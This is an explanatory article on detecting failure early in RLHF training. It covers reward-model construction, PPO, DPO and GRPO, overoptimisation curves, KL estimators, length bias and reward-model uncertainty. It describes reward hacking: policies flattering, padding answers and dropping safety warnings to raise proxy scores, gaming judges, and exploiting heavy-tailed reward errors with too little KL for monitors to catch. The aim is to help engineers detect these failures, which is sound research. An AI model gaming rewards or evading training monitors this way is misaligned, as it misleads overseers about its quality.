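# Early warning signals of failure in reinforcement learning from human feedback

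## What goes wrong in RLHF, and what would count as an early warning?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, which is a different skill from following instructions, and nobody knows how to write a formula for "a good answer" that a computer could maximise. In RLHF, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to score well with that second model. Researchers first developed the technique for simulated robots and Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3. The study's labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

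The reward model only approximates human judgement, yet training maximises its score. That score can keep rising after the answers have stopped improving, so the training logs can look healthy while the model gets worse. Engineers therefore look for other measurements, taken during training, that change before human ratings or benchmark scores fall.

### From demonstrations to a reward model

The pipeline starts with supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors write good answers to sample prompts, then trained GPT-3 to reproduce those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model is the starting point for the policy, the usual name for the language model under training. Engineers also keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, called the reference model, to measure how far the policy has drifted.

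Next come the comparisons. For each of about 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. To turn pairs into scores, most pipelines assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and the gap between two scores fixes the odds of a preference:

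$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance either way, and a gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance. The reward model is a language model with a single number as its output, $r_\phi(x,y)$, and it learns by minimising

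$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the collected pairs. If the reward model puts the preferred answer 2 points ahead, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss, and if it puts that answer 2 points behind, the pair adds 2.13.

This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point themselves by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0. A reward of 3 may not mean the same thing in two different runs, which makes it hard to set an alarm on the absolute value.

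The reward model is also a rough stand-in for human preferences from the start. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some groups of labellers and tested them on another group, the models predicted the preferred answer 69.6% of the time. Labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so much of the error comes from their disagreement, which no reward model could remove. Training still optimises the policy hard against the reward model's scores.

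### Training the policy: PPO and DPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm in the classic pipeline. In each step, the policy answers a batch of prompts and the reward model scores the answers. A separate network, the value model, estimates the expected reward, and the advantage is the actual reward minus this estimate. The update makes tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) more probable where the advantage is positive and less probable where it is negative. A clipping rule limits how far an update can move a token's probability and still improve the training objective.

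The reward in this loop has a second part. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the whole objective as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's. For a single answer the penalty is $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. With $\beta$ at 0.05, an answer whose log-ratio has grown to 20 loses one point of reward.

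The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on text like its training data. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from supervised models, before reinforcement learning had changed how the model wrote, and the 31,000 prompts in the PPO stage had no human labels. As the policy moves away from the reference model, the reward model has to score kinds of answers that no labeller ranked. The penalty slows this drift. Rafailov and colleagues add that it also keeps the answers varied and stops the policy from settling on a single high-scoring one.

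*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the value model. The policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Because the advantage depends on how an answer compares with the rest of its group, GRPO runs often draw far more samples per prompt than PPO runs, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

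Much of the recent evidence on training collapse comes from GRPO with verifiable rewards, where a unit test or a known answer replaces the reward model. Findings about numerical stability plausibly carry over to RLHF because it uses the same optimisation machinery. Findings about how policies exploit the reward carry over much less well, since RLHF relies on a learned reward model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without both the separate reward model and the sampling loop. Rafailov and colleagues started from the objective above, whose exact solution is a policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving that expression for the reward gives

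$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ would be very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt and so cancels when one subtracts the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Putting what remains into the Bradley-Terry model yields a loss that needs nothing beyond the preference pairs and the two language models:

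$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each scaled log-ratio is an implicit reward, and the difference between the two is the margin. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, every implicit reward starts at zero and the loss starts at $\log 2$, about 0.69. Pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly get the most weight in the gradient.

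A PPO run generates new text at every step, so engineers can log reward, length, drift and variety with little extra work. A standard DPO run trains on a fixed set of preference pairs and generates no text. Its log contains the loss and the margins on those pairs, so to see what the policy now writes, someone has to sample from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model).

### Three failures and their directions

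Two quantities are enough to tell the main failures apart: the proxy reward, which is the score that training maximises, and an external quality metric. The external metric can be any measure that training does not optimise, such as human ratings or scores from an outside judge (a language model asked to rate answers). *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) compares successive checkpoints and sorts each change into one of six classes by whether the two quantities rose or fell. Three of these classes matter most here.

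Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises while true quality falls. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. An early checkpoint gives three correct steps. A later one praises the question, spreads the answer over eight headings and leaves out the warning against hot water. The reward rises from 1.2 to 2.0 while human ratings drop from 7 to 5. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains why this tends to happen late in a run. Early in training, a higher proxy score mostly reflects a better answer. Only strong optimisation pushes the policy towards kinds of text that the evaluator hardly saw in its training data, where surface features dominate the score. If that account is right, the policy begins to drift some time before quality falls, and an early warning would have to come from that interval.

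In training collapse, the proxy and the external metric usually fall together. The same prompt now produces "cold water cold water cold water" until the length limit, and the reward model and human readers both score it poorly. Collapse also includes runs in which learning stops. It can overlap with reward hacking, because a policy can settle on one repetitive answer that the reward model scores highly. This counts as reward hacking because the proxy rises while the external metric falls, although anyone reading the output would call the model collapsed.

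Detecting evaluator gaming takes at least two evaluators. Suppose the stain answer gains a confident closing line and a reference to an unnamed laboratory. One judge raises its score from 6 to 8, another lowers its score from 6 to 5, and human readers find the advice no more useful than before. Abahana flags every change that moves two judges' scores in opposite directions. That rule is easy to apply, but it also flags honest disagreement and noise, and it misses any trick that works on both judges.

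### Why external quality scores come late

Training needs warning signals because external quality can't be measured at every step, mainly due to cost. Ouyang and colleagues used human preference ratings on unseen prompts as their main metric, which meant paying trained people to read and compare answers. Bajaj (2026) observes in *Evaluation Blindness* that trusted human evaluation does not run inline with training, so the damage from a gamed reward model can go unnoticed until somebody reviews the deployed system.

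Cheaper judges shorten the delay in detecting a decline in quality, but they don't eliminate it. Abahana's aggressive PPO runs lasted 1,200 steps with a checkpoint every 200, which gives six points on the quality curve. A decline that began at step 610 would not be visible until the checkpoint at step 800.

Sampling noise adds to the delay. Suppose a policy that used to win half of its comparisons against a fixed rival now wins 47%. A drop of that size exceeds two standard errors only after about 1,100 comparisons, and with 200 it is too small to distinguish from noise. A team that runs few comparisons per checkpoint may need to see several bad checkpoints in a row before it believes the trend.

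Averages can also hide failures. If 90 prompts out of 100 improve by 0.2 points and the other ten lose 1.5 points each, the mean still rises. In 3 of Abahana's 12 training settings, the checkpoint averages showed no reward hacking, but a prompt-by-prompt comparison did. With so few settings, the 95% interval for that share runs from 0 to 50%, so the result shows that averages can hide reward hacking but not how often they do.

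### What makes a signal an early warning

A measurement earns the name of early warning if it crosses a threshold fixed beforehand, and does so before the external metric falls. The time between the two events is the lead time:

$$\text{lead time} = t_{\text{fall}} - t_{\text{alarm}}$$

Here $t_{\text{alarm}}$ is the first training step at which the signal crosses its threshold, and $t_{\text{fall}}$ is the first step at which the external metric drops below its earlier best by more than an agreed margin. An alarm at step 400 and a fall at step 700 give a lead time of 300 steps. A signal with a positive lead time is leading, one that moves with the fall is coincident, and one that moves only afterwards is lagging. Coincident and lagging signals help explain a failure but come too late to prevent it.

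Both dates in the formula are approximate. With checkpoints every 200 steps, a fall first visible at step 800 may have happened at any point after step 600, so an alarm at step 400 has a lead time of between 200 and 400 steps. The lead time depends just as much on how the fall is defined. *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict reward hacking before a run begins, dates its onset to the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers hack the reward, so a monitor that fires when 30% already do counts as early. Steps also differ in size between runs, and a lead of 15 steps is long in a run of 100 steps but negligible in a run of 10,000. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, avoid this problem by expressing the distance to a failure as a share of the run's planned budget.

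The signal and its threshold must be fixed beforehand because, with the whole log available, one can nearly always find some curve that bent before the crash and some level that it crossed in time. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training with verifiable rewards, gives an example. In four failed runs of a search agent, the number of search steps per task jumped about 15 training steps before the reward fell, and Verma suggests raising the alarm at 1.5 times the normal number. He calls the multiplier a rule of thumb and says that he calibrated it on those same runs. The jump may well come before the fall in other runs too, but the threshold has not yet been tested on runs that weren't used to set it. The 15-step lead is also measured against a fall in the training reward, not in an outside measure of quality. That difference is large in RLHF because the proxy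 reward does not fall during reward hacking.

An early warning signal must also not be part of the definition of failure. Zhao and colleagues compared 100 failed training runs with 200 matched healthy ones. They had labelled 38 of the failures by a criterion based on KL divergence, and a simple KL threshold caught failures unusually well. They rightly set that result apart from the others, because the threshold was largely detecting the same thing they had used to label those failures.

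A monitor can raise a false alarm in a run that stays healthy, or miss a failure by raising no alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so neither rate is very informative alone. Zhao and colleagues allowed each monitor one false alarm per five healthy runs and counted the failures it caught. Excluding the KL threshold, the best monitor caught 41% of the failures.

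When failures are rare, even a monitor that catches most of them can raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose 10 of 100 runs will fail, and a monitor catches 8 of them but also fires in one healthy run out of five. It raises 26 alarms, of which 18 are false. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the team responds to an alarm. If they save a checkpoint and buy one extra round of human ratings, catching 8 failures may be worth paying for 18 unnecessary rounds. If they stop the run, they lose 18 healthy runs to stop 8 failing ones.

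False alarms often come from mistaking healthy learning for failure. Token entropy, the average spread of the policy's next-token probabilities, drops when a policy gets stuck repeating the same behavior, but also when it becomes confident in the right answer. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports both cases, in agents that learned to act in a task environment rather than in chat models trained on preferences. Entropy declined before the collapses, but in one healthy run it fell to 0.04 just before performance rose from 28% to 59%. Stopping training when entropy got that low would have ended the run before it improved.

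### Correlation over a run is not precedence

Almost every metric drifts in one direction during training. KL divergence from the reference model generally grows, entropy often shrinks, and answers may get longer. If quality declines over the second half of a run, these metrics will correlate with the decline, often strongly, simply because they all have a trend. They follow the same trends in runs that end well, so a correlation computed over the whole run cannot show whether a signal gave warning. Showing that requires checking in each run whether the signal appeared before the decline, and whether it also appears in healthy runs.

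*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), a study of search agents trained with GRPO on automatically checked answers, describes a run in which one signal gave useful early warning of a collapse and another did not. The probability that the policy assigned to correct answers began falling at about step 60, while the reward was still rising. The size of the gradient, which measures how strongly each update pulls on the model's weights, was steady from about step 60 to step 120 and exploded during the collapse, after the reward had already begun to degrade.

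The order in which signals go wrong can also hint at causes, though less firmly. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026), another study of verifiable rewards, examined the training-inference mismatch, the gap between the probabilities that the generating software and the training software assign to the same tokens. The mismatch was often the first measurement to go wrong, and the study suggests that the later disturbances in entropy and gradient size may be side effects of the same underlying fault. The order is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it, since a signal can also come first because it is more sensitive. The mismatch can serve as an early warning either way, but if it is only a more sensitive signal, correcting it won't fix the underlying fault.

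## Do the reward curve and KL divergence give any warning?

Nearly every PPO run logs the mean proxy reward and the KL divergence from the reference model. Neither curve by itself shows when quality starts to fall, since the proxy reward climbs during reward hacking and KL grows in healthy runs too. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model with plain PPO. The losses settled and the reward climbed, but human raters and GPT-4 did not find that higher rewards meant better answers.

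KL is still worth logging because researchers have measured how quality depends on it, and because a sudden jump can expose a fault in the training setup.

### Measuring the fall with a gold reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model so that they could track quality closely throughout a run. They treated the gold model's score as the truth and used the model to label 100,000 pairs of answers. On those labels they trained smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised a language model against each proxy while recording the gold score. The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing, a pattern they call overoptimisation.

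"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared two ways of optimising against a proxy reward model, PPO (mostly without a KL penalty) and best-of-$n$ sampling. Best-of-$n$ involves no training. The starting model writes $n$ answers, and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. The KL divergence from the starting model is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL of about 6 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural).

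Writing $d$ for the square root of KL, the gold reward relative to the starting policy followed these curves:

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) \qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it, with separate values for each method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and confirmed it in a new experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$. In the PPO runs, one value of $\alpha$ fitted every proxy size, while $\beta$ shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, so with a larger reward model the peak comes at a higher KL divergence.

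### Where the peak lies, and why it gives no alarm

The peak of the reinforcement learning curve is where its slope is zero:

$$\frac{dR_{\mathrm{RL}}}{dd} = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

Gold reward returns to its starting value of zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, for example, it peaks near $d = 10.3$, a KL of about 106 nats, and returns to zero near $d = 28$. At that point the policy is no better than before training, although its proxy reward may be the highest of the run.

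Setting an alarm at 106 nats requires values for $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which can't be fitted without gold scores. In a real run, the gold scores would have to be human ratings, which are slow to collect, and an early warning is supposed to come before them. KL itself also doesn't bend when the gold score peaks. Without a penalty, KL in these runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly linearly and mostly shows how long training has run.

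A team could collect some human ratings early, fit the curve and extrapolate, but because of the exponential, a small error in $\beta$ moves the predicted peak a long way. The peak is at 106 nats if $\beta$ is 0.3, 223 if it is 0.27, and 58 if it is 0.33. At $d = 4$, well before any of these peaks, the gold reward is 2.34 for $\beta = 0.3$ and 2.50 for $\beta = 0.27$, a difference that a small human evaluation could miss.

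Reusing the KL at which the gold score peaked in an earlier run is more promising, provided the reward model and the algorithm stay the same. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. This KL value doesn't transfer between algorithms, because PPO reached a much higher KL than best-of-n sampling for a similar gain. A KL penalty didn't help much, because it made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping early would, and didn't raise the gold score at a given KL. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

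The gold model is also a model, so it may share some of the proxy's mistakes. If it does, human readers would notice quality falling before the gold score fell.

### The same question on current models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy can safely drift given the amount of preference data behind its reward model. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. In their theoretical model the true gain cannot exceed

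$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the spread of true rewards and $p$ the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log(pM)$, further drift cannot raise this ceiling. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more nats.

This looks like the threshold that Gao's curves lack, since a team knows $M$ before the run starts, but $p$ is an abstraction that nobody can readily measure. The experiments also used best-of-n sampling and reweighted sampled answers, without PPO training or human labels. PPO uses more KL for the same gain, so a budget in nats taken from these experiments would probably stop a PPO run too early.

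The slow growth with data is better supported than the exact formula. The predicted curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward, but for the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm of $M$ fitted about equally well.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the gap between optimising the gold reward and optimising a proxy depends on the inverse of the KL penalty and on the mean squared error between the two rewards. Measuring that error also requires gold scores. The proof assumes that the proxy's errors cancel out on average, so it doesn't cover systematic biases, such as a bias toward long answers.

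DPO runs can overoptimise too. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) studies the problem with an 8-billion-parameter gold model.

### How training software estimates KL

An exact value would require a sum over every possible answer, so the software estimates KL from answers that the policy has just written. For each token it computes $\rho = \pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the policy's probability for that token divided by the reference model's. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) lists the usual estimators under the names that engineers give them:

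$$k_1 = \log \rho \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log \rho)^2 \qquad k_3 = \frac{1}{\rho} + \log \rho - 1$$

Averaged over the policy's own samples, $k_1$ and $k_3$ are unbiased estimates of the KL divergence, but $k_2$ is generally biased. The value of $k_1$ for a single token can be negative, even though a true KL never is. For example, a token with probability 0.2 under the policy and 0.4 under the reference model contributes −0.69 under $k_1$ and 0.31 under $k_3$.

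The choice of estimator affects when an alarm would go off. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes that $k_3$ has lower variance and that practitioners often prefer it, but one rare token can still dominate the estimate. Suppose the policy samples a token that had probability 0.001 under the policy and 0.5 under the reference model. That token contributes −6.2 under $k_1$ and 493 under $k_3$. In a batch of 10,000 tokens, it would raise the average $k_3$ by 0.05 nats, which could be as large as the drift itself.

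*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) confirms that some estimators can have unbounded variance. It proposes an unbiased estimator that uses the whole next-token distribution at each position and is never noisier than the standard one. A team that sees a spike in KL can recompute it this way before stopping the run.

The samples have to come from the current policy. If a slightly older copy generated them, as often happens in fast training systems, the averages are biased unless they are corrected.

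A KL threshold also depends on whether KL is measured per token or per answer. The KL of an answer is the sum over its tokens, so longer answers accumulate more of it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioner's handbook, treats a KL above 15 nats as a sign that the learning rate is too high. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token answer has a KL of 10 nats and a 400-token answer has a KL of 20. If a team applied the rule to whole answers, an increase in length alone could push the KL above the threshold.

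### Why one average cannot separate useful drift from harmful drift

KL counts every change in the output probabilities, whether or not it matters to the reader. A policy moves away from the reference model whether it learns to number its steps or to flatter. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes raise KL without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal and barely raise KL. Zheng and colleagues saw answers improve greatly with KL close to zero after adding a penalty.

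*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives the clearest example of similar KL values with different outcomes. Its experiments used open Pythia models and replaced the usual KL penalty with a reward for varied outputs. KL grew steadily in the models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and neither collapsed straight away. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised severely at similar KL values. A KL threshold that stopped its training in time would also have stopped the other two for no clear reason.

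Averaging also hides which answers have drifted. A mean KL of 10 nats can come from every answer moving by 10, or from one answer in ten moving by 100 while the rest stay unchanged. In the second case, the text of the answers that moved is worth reading. Logging the highest values in each batch alongside the mean would reveal this pattern with almost no overhead.

### When reward errors have heavy tails

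Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can exploit the reward model heavily while staying close to the reference model, contrary to the usual defence of the KL penalty. They write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. The error has a heavy tail if the probability that the reference model produces an answer with an error above a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that size grows.

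A worked case shows the mechanism. Let the chance of an error above $t$ be $t^{-3}$. Now change the policy so that one answer in 200 has an error above 1,000, and leave everything else alone. The mean proxy reward rises by more than 5 points. The KL is approximately

$$0.005 \log \frac{0.005}{10^{-9}} + 0.995 \log 0.995 \approx 0.07 \text{ nats}$$

The KL divergence is even smaller when the errors are larger and rarer. If one answer in 20,000 has an error above 100,000, the average proxy reward still rises by more than 5 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.001 nats. If the chance of an error above $t$ fell as $e^{-t}$ instead, both versions would require about 5 nats. With heavy tails, then, a policy can get an enormous proxy reward while being no better than the model it started from, and its KL divergence would be too small for a monitor to show anything unusual.

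The theorem establishes that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL would more likely grow together. They also prove that if the errors have light tails and are independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true quality grows without bound as the penalty weakens.

Their tests mostly point to light tails. They examined two open reward models, and the scores looked approximately normal on most samples, with one ambiguous case on random text. They then searched for token sequences that Starling 7B-alpha, the larger of the two, scores unusually highly. Using the best sequence in 1% of answers would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so it cannot rule out worse cases.

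Light tails do not explain the falling gold scores in Gao's experiments, though. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails, because the features that push the error up may also make answers worse. That is plausible for learned reward models, and it means ordinary overoptimisation can occur without heavy tails. The heavy-tailed case is a reason to plot the full distribution of rewards, since a histogram would clearly show one answer in 200 scoring above 1,000 when KL would not. Zheng and colleagues saw a long tail form in the rewards of their plain PPO run, although they don't show that it formed before quality suffered.

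### What KL is good for

Logging KL takes little extra computation, because PPO already computes the policy's and the reference model's probabilities for its penalty. Many teams track both KL from the reference model, which measures total drift, and KL between consecutive versions of the policy, which measures the size of each update. A jump in the per-update value points to the step at which something went wrong. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) plots both beside the reward and treats a low, steady per-update value as evidence of stable training. The policy can still be hacking its reward when training is stable, but unstable training needs attention whether or not hacking is the cause.

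When KL divergence suddenly jumps, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends cutting the learning rate tenfold or adding a penalty that adapts to the drift. This is a sensible immediate response, but it doesn't establish how long before a drop in quality the jump appears.

A smooth reward curve is weaker evidence that a run is healthy than a jump is that something is wrong. Bajaj describes a bug in the GRPO code of TRL, a widely used training library. While correcting a bias in the KL term, the code replaced each token's probability ratio with the average for the whole sequence. Loss and reward looked normal throughout the affected runs. A contributor found the error by comparing the code with DeepSeek-V3's specification.

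### Response length

Length is the easiest signal to measure. Policies often exploit it because, as Wang and colleagues note, surface features are easier to produce than better content.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of PPO's reward gain comes from longer answers. They grouped answers by length into 20-token buckets and compared the reward before and after PPO within each bucket. The average gain within the buckets is the part that longer answers cannot explain.

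| Preference data | Mean length before and after PPO (tokens) | Correlation of reward with length | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (long answers to questions) | 100 → 230 | 0.72 | 2.0% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 203 → 257 | 0.55 | 53.4% |
| RLCD (dialogue) | 59 → 94 | 0.67 | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. When Singhal and colleagues rebalanced the training data by length, the correlation between length and reward fell to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. The original model had been predicting preferences mostly from length.

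The bucket comparison needs no human labels, so a team can repeat it at every checkpoint. If the reward rises overall but stays flat within length buckets, the increase comes from longer responses. The plain correlation between reward and length is a less useful warning because it is already high before policy training starts. It can identify a risky reward model but can't show when the problem starts.

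Neither measurement shows that the answers have become worse. Singhal and colleagues also ran PPO with length as the only reward, aiming at a target length. Simulated raters preferred the results to the starting model's answers 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. Those raters may favour long answers. But *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) cautions that people often prefer detail, and that some users ask for it.

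Answers can also grow longer because of how the loss is calculated. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses PPO for reasoning models, a setting closer to verifiable rewards than to RLHF. When an answer gets a negative reward and the loss is averaged over its tokens, a longer answer gets a smaller penalty per token. So the policy can drift towards long answers without exploiting any flaw in a reward model.

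Responses can also get shorter when training fails. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports PPO runs that collapsed into refusals and unfinished sentences. Answers became shorter and reward dropped suddenly. The value model's error rose before the collapse or at the same time. An alarm on response length therefore needs both an upper and a lower limit.

In one run, Zheng and colleagues saw length, KL and perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the policy finds a text) shift markedly at the same time as reward and human judgement diverged, so that run doesn't show that these measures give advance warning. Length and perplexity also changed early in all of their runs, including the stable ones, so an alarm based on early changes alone would have gone off every time.

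### Repetition and lexical diversity

A simple measure of repetition divides the number of different word sequences in a text by the total number of sequences:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-word sequences}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-word sequences}}$$

Distinct-2 is the fraction of two-word sequences in a text that are different from one another. "Cold water cold water cold water" scores 0.4 because it contains five two-word sequences but only two different ones. A sharp fall in the score shows that a policy is repeating itself. Computed over several answers to the same prompt, the score also shows when a policy has settled on one template, even if each answer reads well alone. Long texts reuse common words, so the comparison is fair only between samples of equal length. Otherwise, a healthy increase in detail looks like a loss of variety.

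These counts miss any reward hack written in varied prose. For example, they would not flag a stain-removal answer with eight headings, compliments that are worded differently each time, and no warning about hot water.

There is little evidence that diversity falls before quality does. Zheng and colleagues' collapsed policy wrote uniformly longer answers with lower perplexity, which is consistent with a loss of diversity, but they did not say when the change happened. Bajaj relays a case from a deployed system in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while output diversity fell 6.5-fold. Because accuracy never fell during those periods, the case can't show how far in advance a drop in diversity would warn of a drop in accuracy.

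## Does reward-model uncertainty rise before quality falls?

Reward-model uncertainty is a more direct measure of whether the reward model can still score the policy's answers accurately than KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved. The reward model's uncertainty should rise as the answers become less like its training data, and engineers might see that rise while the answers are still good.

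A reward of 3 looks the same whether the reward model saw thousands of similar answers in training or none. The Bradley-Terry probability doesn't help much either, because a prediction of 50% can mean that people are split between two answers or that the model had too little training data to predict which one they prefer. Uncertainty due to missing data is called epistemic uncertainty, and this is the part that should grow as the policy drifts.

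*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces overoptimisation to this drift. After the first policy update, even unlimited comparisons of the supervised model's answers would not necessarily give the reward model the right parameters. Repeatedly correcting the reward model for the drift led to a higher final reward without new labels.

Uncertainty can also rise in a healthy run, because a policy that learns to write better than the supervised model produces text unlike the reward model's training data.

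### The spread of an ensemble

The most common estimate comes from training several reward models with different random seeds, or on different resamples of the data, and comparing their scores. For $K$ models with scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$ for the same answer, the uncertainty is the standard deviation:

$$u_{\mathrm{ens}}(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y) - \bar r(x,y)\big)^2}$$

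Suppose three reward models score an early answer about a wine stain at 1.1, 1.0 and 1.2. The mean is 1.1 and the spread is 0.10. A later checkpoint's answer scores 3.0, 1.4 and 2.5. The mean has risen to 2.3, which looks like progress, but the spread has grown to 0.82. Another answer, with eight headings and no warning about hot water, scores 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1. This answer is bad, but the spread is back to 0.10 because all three models learned from raters who liked headings.

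The spread can also be large when the models agree on every comparison. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change when a constant is added to all of a model's scores, so one model can score every answer 5 points higher than another. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, prevents this by adding a term to the loss that pulls the scores towards zero.

Small ensembles give noisy estimates of reward uncertainty. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) put the relative error of a variance estimated from five models at about 71%, and the same formula gives 100% for three models. The spread of scores on a single answer is therefore unreliable, and the average spread over a batch is better to plot.

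An ensemble of $K$ full models needs $K$ times as much memory and $K$ times as much compute for training and scoring. Lighter versions share one frozen language model and train only several small output networks or several LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights). Errors that arise in the shared model are common to every member, so they don't show up in the spread of the members' scores.

### Monte Carlo dropout

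Dropout sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero during training. Engineers normally switch it off afterwards. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and score the same answer $K$ times, with a different random mask $m^{(k)}$ each time:

$$u_{\mathrm{MC}}(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r(x,y;m^{(k)}) - \bar r(x,y)\big)^2}$$

This requires only one trained model. If dropout is applied only just before the final layer, as in the version that *RewardUQ* tests on a DPO-trained model, the earlier layers, which use most of the compute, run once per answer, and only the dropout and final layer are repeated.

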